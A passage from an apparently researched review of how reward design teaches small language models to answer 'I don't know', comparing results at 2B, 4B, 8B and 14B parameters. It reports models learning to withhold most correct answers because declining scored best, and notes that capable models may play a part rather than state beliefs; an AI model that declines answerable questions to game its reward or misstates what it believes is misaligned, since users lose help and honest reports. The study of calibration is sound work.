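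In the medical tests, the 2B model stopped answering entirely under a reward that the 4B model handled fairly well. This could be evidence for a minimum size, and Jha and colleagues suggest that the larger model is better calibrated, but the models' different accuracy offers another explanation. When it had to answer everything, the 2B model was right 46.8% of the time, so it would average −0.06 points per question by always answering and 0.3 by always declining. The 4B model was right 67.5% of the time and would average 0.35 by always answering. The same reward therefore favoured declining for the 2B model and answering for the 4B model. This is the rule that Bottman and Oblomkov found, with "I don't know" as the safe option. A lower reward for declining worked better for the 2B model, though a reward of −0.25 barely changed its behaviour. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small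 differences in these figures mean little.

Even the middle setting, in which "I don't know" earned no reward, suggests that the 2B model had some ability to tell which of its answers were right. About 71% of the answers it still gave were correct, compared with about 48% before training. It withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones, but it also withheld most of the correct ones.

Larger models can also learn to abstain before they have learned to answer. *KARL* (2026) describes this in Llama-3.1-8B. The training method compares several responses to the same question, and early on many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores highest in those groups, so the model learns to do it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, got no consistent benefit from reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, although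 they trained it on only 504 questions. They got better results by training a separate adapter to judge the unmodified model's answers. On trivia questions, this system answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on the model's own confidence. On a second set of questions, the system still scored worse than if it had declined everything.

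Truthfulness is the kind of honesty that most clearly improves with model size, and calibration also improved with size in the models of 2022. Larger models are not reliably better at saying what they believe, and may be worse once they are capable enough to hold beliefs and play a part. Whether a model declines to answer depends mainly on what its training rewards, at both 1.7B and 405B parameters, but a small model needs a different reward from a large one because it is wrong more often. None of these studies trained a model under 1B to abstain, and the best result at 1.7B comes from a single kind of puzzle. It is still an open question whether a model that small could learn the limits of its knowledge across all the subjects people ask about.
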